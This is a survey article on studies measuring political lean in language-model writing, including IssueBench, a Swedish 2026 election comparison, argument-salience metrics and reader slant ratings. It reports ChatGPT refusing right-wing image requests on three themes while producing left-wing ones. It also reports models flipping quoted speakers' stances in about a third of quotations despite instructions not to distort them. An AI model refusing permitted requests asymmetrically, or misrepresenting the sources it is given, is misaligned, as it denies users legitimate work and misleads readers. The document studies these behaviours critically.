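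The labels therefore capture the direction of a text more reliably than its strength. They are also coarse. The judge's instructions, printed in the first version of *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), describe "mostly pro" as about 90 per cent favourable and "neutral" as roughly balanced, so a text that gives 70 per cent of its space to one side fits neither well. Measuring argument salience, the emphasis a text gives to each argument, requires other methods.

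### What the models wrote by default

Röttger and colleagues collected text from eight models in November 2024 and added DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini in July 2025, so most of the results describe models that are now two years old.

A model counts as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its texts get the same label. The number of clear stances ranged from 156 of the 212 issues for the smallest Llama model to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. These totals overstate how often the models took a side, because "neutral" counts as a stance. Of GPT-4o-mini's 180 clear stances, 67 were favourable, 69 neutral and 44 unfavourable. The 212 issues also include 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which hardly anyone wants a balanced essay. Even without those 25, GPT-4o-mini usually took a side on at least 86 issues, though the prompt hadn't asked for one.

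Its texts were most consistently neutral on subjects such as the ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, and Democrats and Republicans. They were most consistently favourable towards gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. Röttger and colleagues point out that Americans disagree about reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language, as they do about abortion.

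Part of the difference may come from how the issues were worded. "Helping the homeless" describes a good deed, so an essay about it will naturally discuss how to help, whereas "the ethics of abortion" refers to a debate. "Higher taxes to pay for homeless shelters" might have produced more mixed results.

The models mostly took the side that a prompt specified. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 issues with the positive framing, and consistently unfavourable ones on 197 with the negative framing. On many of these issues, most of its texts also mentioned the opposing view without being asked to. When models wrote a larger share of exclusively favourable texts on an issue by default, they tended to write a smaller share of exclusively unfavourable ones when the prompt called for criticism (a correlation of −0.58 across issues).

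### Comparing essays with voters

A lean in the models' texts could still match a lean in the public. To find out, Röttger and colleagues used data from iSideWith.com, a website where millions of volunteers answer yes-or-no questions about politics. Twenty of the questions corresponded directly to issues in IssueBench. For each, the researchers took the answers of American visitors who identified as Democratic or Republican voters and calculated a net score. They did the same for the models' texts:

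$$s_{\text{voters}} = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}, \qquad s_{\text{model}} = (p_1 + p_2) - (p_4 + p_5),$$

where *p* is the share of voters who gave an answer or the share of texts with a label. Both scores run from −1, when everyone is against, to +1, when everyone is in favour.

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On legalising same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Democrats scored +0.96 and Republicans −0.24.

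In the first version of the paper, Röttger and colleagues found that the largest model in each of four families agreed more with Democratic voters than with American voters overall, as measured by distance. These models were 0.27 to 0.29 from Democrats and 0.39 to 0.42 from all American voters on the site, whatever their party.

A model that never takes a side could still have a distance of about 0.4 from all voters. Suppose again that the public supports a policy by 70 to 30, which gives it a net score of +0.40. A model that writes 70 favourable and 30 unfavourable texts has the same score, so its distance is zero. A model that always sides with the majority scores +1, a distance of 0.60, and one that always writes balanced texts scores 0, a distance of 0.40. The difference between a model's distances from the two parties is better evidence of a lean. A model that wrote only neutral texts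 could be 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans only if Republicans were far more united than Democrats on these issues.

Röttger and colleagues report that the models were more extreme than the voters of either party on eight of the 20 issues, but the same peculiarity affects this finding. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats scored −0.04 and the models between −0.51 and −0.47. Voters would score −0.5 if 25% supported the death penalty and 75% opposed it. A model can get the same score by criticising the death penalty in half of its texts and staying neutral in the other half, which many people would not call extreme.

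The researchers acknowledge that volunteers on a website may not represent American voters, and that the 20 issues that happen to appear in both sources may not represent American politics. Still, the study is one of the few that directly compare what models write in realistic tasks with what large numbers of voters say.

### ChatGPT's picture of the average American

The Pew Research Center's 2021 survey avoids the problem of volunteers because its sample represents the adult population. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used this survey to improve on the earlier test that compared ChatGPT with its own imitation of a Democrat. They told an early version of GPT-4 to answer 19 questions as an average American, did this 200 times, and compared its average answers with those of the survey's respondents.

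Motoki and colleagues checked how closely the average answers of all Americans, and of GPT-4 imitating them, followed the answers of left-wing Americans, meaning respondents who felt warmly about Joe Biden and coldly about Donald Trump. When the left-wing average was 0.10 higher on one question than on another, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of all Americans tended to be about 0.045 higher and GPT-4's imitation about 0.075 higher. Both had little relation to the answers of right-wing Americans. They conclude that the public leaned left on these questions and that GPT-4's version of the public leaned further left.

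The regression results support this conclusion less firmly than the slopes suggest. GPT-4's averages rose and fell more steeply with left-wing answers than the real public's did, but did not follow them more closely. Left-wing answers accounted for 54 per cent of the variation between questions in GPT-4's averages, compared with 63 per cent in the public's. The steeper slope could also arise if 200 imitated Americans agree with one another more than 200 real ones do. And because GPT-4 was playing a role, the test did not measure how it responds by default.

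In a second test, the model wrote short opinion essays on the 19 themes of the questions, 20 each from a "general", a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A program then scored how similar the general essays were in meaning to the other two kinds. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and tied on two. No voters took part in this comparison, so it has the same weakness as the 2023 study.

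Motoki and colleagues also report refusals, but only of image requests. In early 2024, they asked ChatGPT to illustrate each theme from the same three perspectives. It refused to produce a right-wing picture for three themes (racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and acceptance of transgender people), on the grounds that the picture could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". It never refused a left-wing picture, and it complied when the researchers asked for a "moderate right-wing perspective" instead. The asymmetry is clear, but the refusals covered only three themes and the system is old.

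### Parties instead of voters: the Swedish election of 2026

Finding that a text agrees with a party doesn't show that it agrees with the party's voters, because a party usually has one position on an issue while its voters can be divided. Democratic voters on iSideWith split almost evenly on the death penalty, so a text that agreed with the party's position, for or against, would contradict about half of them.

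In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) compared six models with parties before the Swedish parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 propositions from three popular Swedish voting advice applications, such as "An aviation tax should be introduced", and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 IssueBench writing tasks, translated into Swedish, and the three framings. This gave 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and a version of OpenAI's GPT from May 2026.

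The researchers collected the texts between 30 July and 12 August, one per prompt, at temperature zero. About 1.3 per cent were blank, mostly from DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the rest into the six IssueBench categories. Fewer than 1 per cent were refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to label independently, but had not completed this check when they released their results, so Gemini's accuracy on these Swedish texts is uncertain.

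For each model, the table shows the number of issues on which most texts were exclusively favourable under the neutral framing, and the number on which most were neutral. The last four columns give each model's distance from four of the eight parties in parliament, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Only pro | Neutral | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
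| Claude | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 2 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, though it had a "mostly pro" majority on five issues. Grok was the most one-sided. The issues missing from each row had no majority category. No model had an unfavourable majority on any of the 107 issues.

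#### What "pro" means

Bruinsma and colleagues warn that these labels don't indicate left or right positions. "Pro" means agreement with the proposition as written, and some propositions are left-wing while others are right-wing. The list includes both "Taxes on income should be lowered" and "The rich should pay more tax", so a model that argued for both would be labelled "pro" twice without taking a consistent position on the left–right scale.

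The gender issues show this in the actual results. To find a model's position on an issue, the researchers gave each text a value from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con" and averaged them, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts with the label "only pro", 1 "mostly pro", 25 neutral, 17 "mostly con" and 20 "only con", so its position was

$$\frac{2 \times 11 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 25 - 1 \times 17 - 2 \times 20}{74} = -0.46.$$

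The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the conservative side both times, opposing the first proposition and supporting the second. The other models on average favoured both, although the first would extend legal recognition and the second would abolish an existing reform.

A tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes would explain this, and the prompts may have encouraged it. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that replies with a wholly favourable essay has arguably done what the user wanted. Grok may therefore have been one-sided on 50 issues partly because it follows instructions more literally, and GPT may have been neutral on 77 partly because it is less inclined to argue a case.

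This can't explain all of Grok's results, because its differences from the other five models followed a political pattern. Grok was more favourable than the others to deporting people with dual citizenship, banning burqas and niqabs in public, and sending children to prison. The largest gap was over requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

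All six models generally followed explicit instructions to take a side. Between 83 and 93 per cent of each model's texts were favourable under the positive framing, and between 97 and 99 per cent were unfavourable under the negative one.

#### How close the models were to the parties

The voting advice applications give each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each of the 97 issues taken from them. The distance between a model and a party is the average difference between their positions:

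$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|,$$

where *b* is the model's position on an issue and *p* is the party's. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the largest in Sweden, were the closest to all six models. The margins were tiny in some cases. For Grok, the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister, were only about 0.002 further away, and for GPT the Centre Party was practically level with the Social Democrats. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. They conclude that no model had a clear preference for a party.

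The measure also makes such a preference hard to detect. A party can never have a position of 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 away from every party. It would be closest to whichever party most often had the milder positions of −1 or +1, even if the model had no political preference. GPT came close to writing only neutral texts, and its distances from all eight parties were between 1.52 and 1.78. It was slightly closer to the Social Democrats than to the other parties, which may be because it agrees with their policies, because they tend to avoid strong positions, or both.

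None of this shows what Swedish voters think. Sweden's parliament has eight parties, and even the largest represents a minority of voters, some of whom will disagree with it on particular issues. To compare the models with the public, researchers would have to put the same propositions to a representative sample of Swedes.

### The vocabulary of politicians

A text can also resemble one side's language without arguing for its policies. Rozado (2025) compared the language of models with that of members of the US Congress in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He identified 1,000 two-word phrases that Democratic members use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans use much more, such as "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". He then had models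 write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured which party's phrases they used.

All the chat models Rozado tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, were closer to the Democrats. Models with only pretraining leaned the same way, but much less. To check the method, he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

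That is good support for using the method on news, but Rozado raises a problem with applying it to models. A model he included that was trained on right-wing material used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases, whereas its left-wing counterpart used far more Democratic ones. The left-wing model may have been more partisan, or phrases like "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than phrases like "balanced budget", in which case a writer with no political leaning would look like a Democrat.

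He therefore used three other methods. A language model judged the policy recommendations to be mostly left-leaning, and texts about 290 public figures were more positive about those on the left. He also gave the models a set of political orientation tests. Chat models leaned left on all three methods, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the result. Still, none of the four methods involved voters. Members of Congress choose their words to win arguments, and a citizen who says "gun violence" may well oppose gun control.

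### News articles with a known mix of opinions

In most of these studies, a model's only information about public opinion comes from its training. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, put the opinions into the prompt. They gave seven models ten statements on a topic, each from a named speaker, and asked for a news article. The statements were split between left and right in five ratios, from 1:9 to 9:1. With 31 topics, this produced 10,850 articles. A language model wrote the statements, so they were not survey data, but the researchers knew the exact split of views in this "public" and could check whether an article reflected it.

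When the statements split five to five, only 6.5 to 23.9 per cent of the articles were neutral, depending on the model. However, the prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. A version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote left-leaning articles 62 per cent of the time. Its articles were also 25 percentage points more likely to side with the minority when the minority was on the left than when it was on the right. For GPT-4o, this difference was practically zero.

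GPT-4o's results show that a model's forced choices can be a poor guide to what it writes. Yoo and Shin first had the models choose between pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements, and GPT-4o chose the left-wing one 98 per cent of the time. Yet 47 per cent of its articles leaned right, apparently because it followed the statements in the prompt.

The models were under strict instructions not to distort what the speakers had said, but all seven did. Between 33 and 38 per cent of the quotations flipped the speaker's stance, replacing a right-wing statement with a left-wing one or the reverse. In the DeepSeek model's articles, 67 per cent of the flips were from right to left, compared with 52 per cent in GPT-4o's.

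GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed almost perfectly with two human readers on a test set of 150 articles, though all of these were about immigration and came from a single model. If the rates are right, the flips are a serious fault even where those in opposite directions cancel out, because an article could contain the correct proportion of left-wing and right-wing quotations while misrepresenting a third of the people it quotes.

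### Why the results differ

The American comparison found a clear lean towards one party's voters, while the Swedish one found no significant preference for any party. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context plays a role, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States on matters such as taxes and welfare. Text that sounds like a Democrat's in America might be unremarkable in Sweden. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their models, issues, judges and measures, and the American one used voters for comparison while the Swedish one used parties. Because the methods differ, the same texts could have produced a clear result in the first study and an unclear one in the second.

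Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested the effect of language by giving two American and two Chinese models the same tasks in English and Chinese. The tasks covered 60 issues drawn from news coverage of the United States and China. On issues about China, 10.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's texts were exclusively favourable in English and 30.2 per cent in Chinese. For the American model Llama 3.3, the share rose from 7.0 to 16.7 per cent. Overall, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin. Results from English prompts may therefore not apply to people who use the same model in another language.

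The studies also disagree about how much models differ. Röttger and colleagues found their ten models strikingly similar, with the main exceptions on Chinese politics, where DeepSeek and the Chinese model Qwen were less critical. In the Swedish study, GPT and Grok stood apart from the rest. Grok-3-mini had a neutral majority on 78 of 212 issues in IssueBench, more than any other model, while Grok 4.3 had one on only 9 of 107 Swedish issues, the fewest of any model. GPT changed in the opposite direction, from 69 of 212 for GPT-4o-mini to 77 of 107 for its successor. Developers may have changed their models in different ways between 2024 and 2026. The prompts also changed, from topics to propositions, which give a model more opportunity to argue a case or decline to. Separating the two explanations would require running the old and new models on the same prompts.

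The task can change the direction of a lean as well as its size. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still shifted the posts' stances systematically. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and every other topic in the set except atheism. A general tendency to make text more positive would explain this pattern better than a partisan lean.

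Tsirtsis and colleagues also had the models state their own view of each topic. These views had a correlation of only 0.41 with the shifts that the models' edits made to users' posts. On atheism, the models stated favourable views, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable.

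## When a text gives both sides, does it treat them equally?

A text can mention every view on an issue and still favour one of them, as the invented answer about homelessness did. It can give one side more space, put that side's arguments first, or bring up the other side's arguments only to reject them. The IssueBench labels are too coarse to capture much of this. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) looks at the separate arguments inside each answer.

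### Comparing answers with a list of arguments

Finding out what an answer leaves out requires a list of what it could have included. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used ArgKP, a public collection of arguments on 28 debate topics such as school uniforms, capital punishment, cannabis and austerity. Crowd workers wrote short arguments about each topic, and a professional debater condensed these into up to seven "key points" per side. One key point against capital punishment is that it is irreversible. Of the 243 key points, 127 support the topic statements and 116 oppose them.

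The researchers turned each statement into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and put it to eight models. Four were closed (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4), and anyone can download the other four (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2). The researchers asked for answers of at most 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or with no limit. They requested five answers for each combination of question, model and length, making 6,720 requests. They analysed 6,645 answers, because two models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex.

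An LLM judge then checked every answer against every key point on its topic. The answer could assert the point, dismiss it or not mention it. "While some argue X, this is a genuine concern" asserts X, whereas an answer that mentions X only to rebut it dismisses X. From these verdicts and from word counts, the researchers calculated five measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts |
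| Priority | Which key points a model keeps when its answer has to be short |
| Elaboration | The share of an answer's words that goes to each key point |
| Position | The side that the first argument in an answer supports |
| Assertion asymmetry | How much the balance between the sides shifts when dismissed arguments no longer count |

Priority assumes that an argument that appears in a 50-word answer matters more to the result than one that appears only in longer answers. A key point is "core" for a model if at least three of the model's five answers at each word limit from 50 to 200 assert it. It is "contextual" if this happens at only some of those limits, "marginal" if the model sometimes asserts it but never in three of the five answers at any limit, and "absent" if the model never asserts it. The tiers have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

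For elaboration, the judge assigns words to key points. If a phrase expresses several key points at once, they share its words equally. The number of words for key point *a* is therefore

$$S(a) = d_a + \sum_{s} \frac{\text{len}_s}{\text{owns}_s},$$

where *d* is the number of words that express only this key point, *len* is the length of a shared phrase *s*, and *owns* is the number of key points that the phrase expresses. Dividing *S(a)* by the length of the answer gives the key point's share. Connectives, hedges such as "might", and arguments that are not on the list don't count towards any key point.

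### A 100-word answer about school uniforms

Suppose a model uses exactly 100 words to answer the question "Should we abandon the use of school uniform?", and the judge finds four key points in the answer, in this order:

| Key point | Side | Words | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms harm self-expression | Against uniforms | 24 | Asserted |
| Uniforms are expensive | Against uniforms | 16 | Asserted |
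| Uniforms reduce bullying | For uniforms | 12 | Asserted |
| Uniforms encourage discipline | For uniforms | 8 | Dismissed |

The first two key points share a four-word phrase, so each point's total includes two of those words. The other 40 words of the answer are an introduction, connectives, hedges and a conclusion.

The case against uniforms gets 40 per cent of the answer and the case for them gets 20 per cent. One way to express the imbalance is to divide the difference by the total for both sides:

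$$\frac{40 - 20}{40 + 20} = 0.33.$$

If only asserted arguments count, the case for uniforms drops to 12 words and the result is (40 − 12)/(40 + 12) = 0.54. The assertion asymmetry is the difference between the two results, or 0.21. The answer also opens with an argument against uniforms. It asserts three of the ten key points that ArgKP lists on this topic, so its coverage is 30 per cent.

### Which arguments the models emphasised

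No model asserted more than 58.4 per cent of the key points on average, even when it was allowed 1,000 words. Coverage at that limit differed mainly because the models wrote different amounts. Grok 4 averaged 280 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared answers of similar length, up to 500 words, the models' coverage was nearly the same. In answers of up to 100 words, coverage was between 25 and 33 per cent, or two or three key points on a typical topic. An answer this short omits most of the arguments, so it matters a great deal which ones the model includes.

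To see whether the choices had a political direction, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o independently sort the two sides of each topic on the social and economic axes of the Political Compass Test. The social axis runs from libertarian, which stresses individual freedom, to authoritarian, which stresses order, tradition and collective norms. The researchers kept and checked the labels on which both models agreed. Nineteen topics involved the social axis and nine the economic one.

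A model's tilt on an axis is, roughly, the emphasis it gives to libertarian or left-wing key points minus the emphasis it gives to authoritarian or right-wing ones, as a proportion of the total. On this reading, a tilt of +0.30 is a split of about 65 to 35. The list itself contains slightly more libertarian and left-wing key points, so a model that treated all of them alike would still have a tilt of +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic one. The averages that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan give in their text include this baseline. Here they are with the baseline subtracted:

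| Measure | Axis | Average tilt | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Social | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Priority | Economic | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Elaboration | Social | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Elaboration | Economic | +0.31 | +0.25 |

All eight models leaned libertarian and left on both measures. They leaned the same way on coverage, except that Grok 4 was slightly below the economic baseline. Grok 4 also had the weakest economic lean on the other two measures, small enough that it could be due to variation between runs.

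The average economic tilt for elaboration is +0.31, which is close to the two-to-one split in the school uniform example and larger than the economic tilt for priority. In short answers, the models chose left-wing economic arguments only somewhat more often than right-wing ones, but in longer answers they wrote considerably more words about the left-wing arguments. Counting arguments without measuring their length would therefore understate the lean on economic topics.

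The order and wording of the arguments mostly favoured the same side. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5 per cent of the time on social topics and with a left-wing one 57.3 per cent of the time on economic topics. On social topics, the models dismissed 9.6 per cent of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, compared with 2.0 per cent of the libertarian ones. Leaving out dismissed arguments moved the balance further towards the libertarian side for every model, by 0.07 on average. On economic topics, the average shift was only 0.03, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 the balance moved slightly to the right.

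The figures for opening arguments are the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers compare them with 50 per cent, but a model might begin by arguing for whatever the question proposes. The libertarian side supports the proposal in seven of the first 12 social topics on their list, so a model that always did this would open with the libertarian side on 58 per cent of them. The difference in how often models dismiss their opening arguments is harder to explain this way.

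The models also took positions. Between 10 and 23 per cent of their words, depending on the model, were in sentences that committed to a conclusion or recommendation, although the questions were neutral. (A specific compromise counts as a commitment, but "it is up to each school" does not.)

### What an uneven emphasis can mean

This study counts arguments for gun ownership, homeschooling and abandoning marriage as libertarian, so the label doesn't mean "liberal" in the American sense, and the social tilt can't be translated into support for Democrats. The tilt also doesn't show whether the models were closer to the public than an even split would have been, because ArgKP records which arguments exist but not how many people accept them. If most voters found the libertarian arguments on a topic more convincing, a model that followed OpenAI's rule of giving more room to widely accepted positions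 would have a positive tilt too.

Some arguments are also better than others. The key points on cannabis include both that legalisation will reduce the black market and that it will boost it. These are opposite factual predictions, so giving them equal space could create a false balance. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure how much arguments are emphasised, not whether they are sound. To find out how much of the tilt reflects evidence, someone would have to separate the key points that evidence can settle from those that depend on values, and calculate the tilt for each group.

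The economic results come from only nine topics, including subsidies, austerity and affirmative action. All the topics are in English. The list of key points is fixed, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that the debater left out. The four closed models already had successors when the researchers tested them in July and August 2026. The open models were newer and leaned the same way, but this doesn't establish how the latest closed models behave.

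The LLM judge is less of a worry because it agreed with two human annotators on whether answers asserted, dismissed or omitted a key point at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Dismissals were the hardest category for both the judge and the annotators. The judge agreed with the two annotators on 80 and 82 per cent of them, and the annotators agreed with each other on 78 per cent. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) gave models paragraphs containing a mixture of opinions and found that they tended to count too many viewpoints and to misread concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it. The assertion asymmetry depends on telling points a writer asserts from points a writer only concedes, so it deserves less confidence than the word counts.

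### Asking people whether an answer represents them

A list of the arguments in an answer doesn't show whether people who hold a view would recognise it there. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, choosing participants to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions without a factual answer, 15 about political controversies and 45 about subjects such as work, religion and family.

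For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, read answers from eight models and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants, indicating whether they agreed with each.

A clustering program used the votes to group people who tended to agree and disagree with the same statements. Each group counted as one viewpoint, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance what the sides were. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group rate the answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that a model's answers cover, averaged over the questions.

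On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that represented only these two groups would score 2/6, or 0.33. A version of the score weighted by group size would give about 0.66. The two versions suit different ideas of balance, because the first counts a view held by 5 per cent as much as one held by 61 per cent, while the second rewards a model for satisfying the largest groups.

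The eight models had unweighted scores between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so their answers typically represented more than one group but fewer than half. Their weighted scores averaged 0.48. A model that represented only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the unweighted score still rose only to 0.687.

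A group that gives an answer an average rating of 3.9 counts as unrepresented, even though its members may have found their view in the answer but thought it was too brief or poorly put. These scores therefore don't mean that the answers left out more than half of the views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. That noise could make it harder for models to cover the majority.

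An answer that represents more people may not look more neutral. The researchers compared coverage of viewpoints with readers' ratings of political slant from a separate study, which were available for seven of the models and the 15 political questions. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, but readers rated it among the most slanted. This may be because a bland answer can offend nobody yet represent few people. With only seven models, though, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

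Running such a study for each new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report an average correlation of 0.88 between the resulting ranking of models and the human one. This overstates how well the predictions work, because they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was second from last in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could change their order, but the automated version still seems unsuitable for deciding which of two similar models is more pluralistic.

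Both the key points and the clusters depend on who contributed to them. Wu and Bodhwani write that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints that its data collection makes visible. The OvertonScore describes the range of opinion among Americans who take online surveys.

Coverage can also change during a conversation. *PluralEval*, the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), breaks real online discussions into separate claims and counts how many a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer claims after users revealed their beliefs. Tests with neutral questions may therefore overstate how many views a model gives people who have already taken a side.

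Developers can train models to cover more views, but this may not make the emphasis more equal. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, the training rewards a model for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list, for not repeating itself and for using the right format. After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 37 per cent higher on coverage than a model almost seven times its size that had not been trained this way. But the reward does not depend on how much space each perspective gets, so the trained model could still write four sentences about one view and half a sentence about another.

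### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with much shorter answers. Its reporter Kevin Schaul put political questions designed by researchers to six models and asked for answers of 30 words, as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The results, with the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, were as follows:

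| Model | Left only (%) | Right only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 0 | 93 |

Arya is a model from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model as conservative. Only one of GPT-5.5's answers gave only right-leaning arguments, and it made up 3 per cent of that model's total, which implies a small set of about 30 questions.

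Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the same answer. Grok gave only one side in 73 per cent of its answers, but was fairly even overall because some of these leaned left and others right. Although Claude had a much larger gap between left and right than Grok, it gave both sides twice as often.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty without giving the other side, although The Decoder points out that Gallup polls have found majority support for it in the United States for decades. Gemini had a different problem. It was the only model to offer an argument in favour of the United States using its military to conquer new territory. The argument was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder warns that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific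 consensus or universal human rights, so a missing argument was not always a fault.

#### Why GPT looked neutral in Sweden

In the Post's test, GPT was the most one-sided to the left. Less than two months later, Bruinsma and colleagues found it to be the most neutral of their six models, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 Swedish issues.

The scoring rules are unlikely to be the reason. An answer with 25 words for the left and five for the right would count as "both" for the Post, but probably not as neutral in the Swedish study. If anything, the Post's rule should have made GPT look more balanced.

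Length is a more plausible explanation. The Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens, enough for several arguments on each side, while a 30-word answer may have room for only one or two. But Gemini gave both sides in almost every 30-word answer, so the limit did not force any model to drop a side. The limit could explain GPT's result only if GPT reacts to it very differently, perhaps by giving a direct verdict where Gemini briefly summarizes the debate.

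The models may also have differed. OpenAI's model was GPT-5.5 in the Post's test and a chat version from May 2026 in the Swedish one, and the two may have had different training or instructions. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were in both tests, and their responses mostly took sides in each. The tests also used different languages and tasks, and a question about American policy may be more likely to draw an opinion than a request for a Swedish press release.

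Nobody has yet separated these explanations. The six length conditions in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study would be a good way to start, but the OpenAI model they tested was the older GPT-4o. Asking both recent GPT versions the same questions, in English and Swedish and with limits from 30 to 1,000 words, would show whether GPT becomes more balanced when it can give longer answers.

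## Do people who disagree accept the same answer as fair?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked readers whether an answer represented their own view. Other researchers ask readers whether an answer is slanted or fair, then compare the judgments of people with opposing views. These judgments may differ widely, since someone with firm views may see any concession to the other side as unfair.

### Readers as judges of slant

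In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and defunding the police. They then had 10,007 Americans make 18 assessments each of the answers, for a total of 180,126. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), an announcement from Westwood's research group, Polarization Research Lab, describes head-to-head comparisons of anonymous answers.

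Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgements for each model, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and participants saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and participants saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

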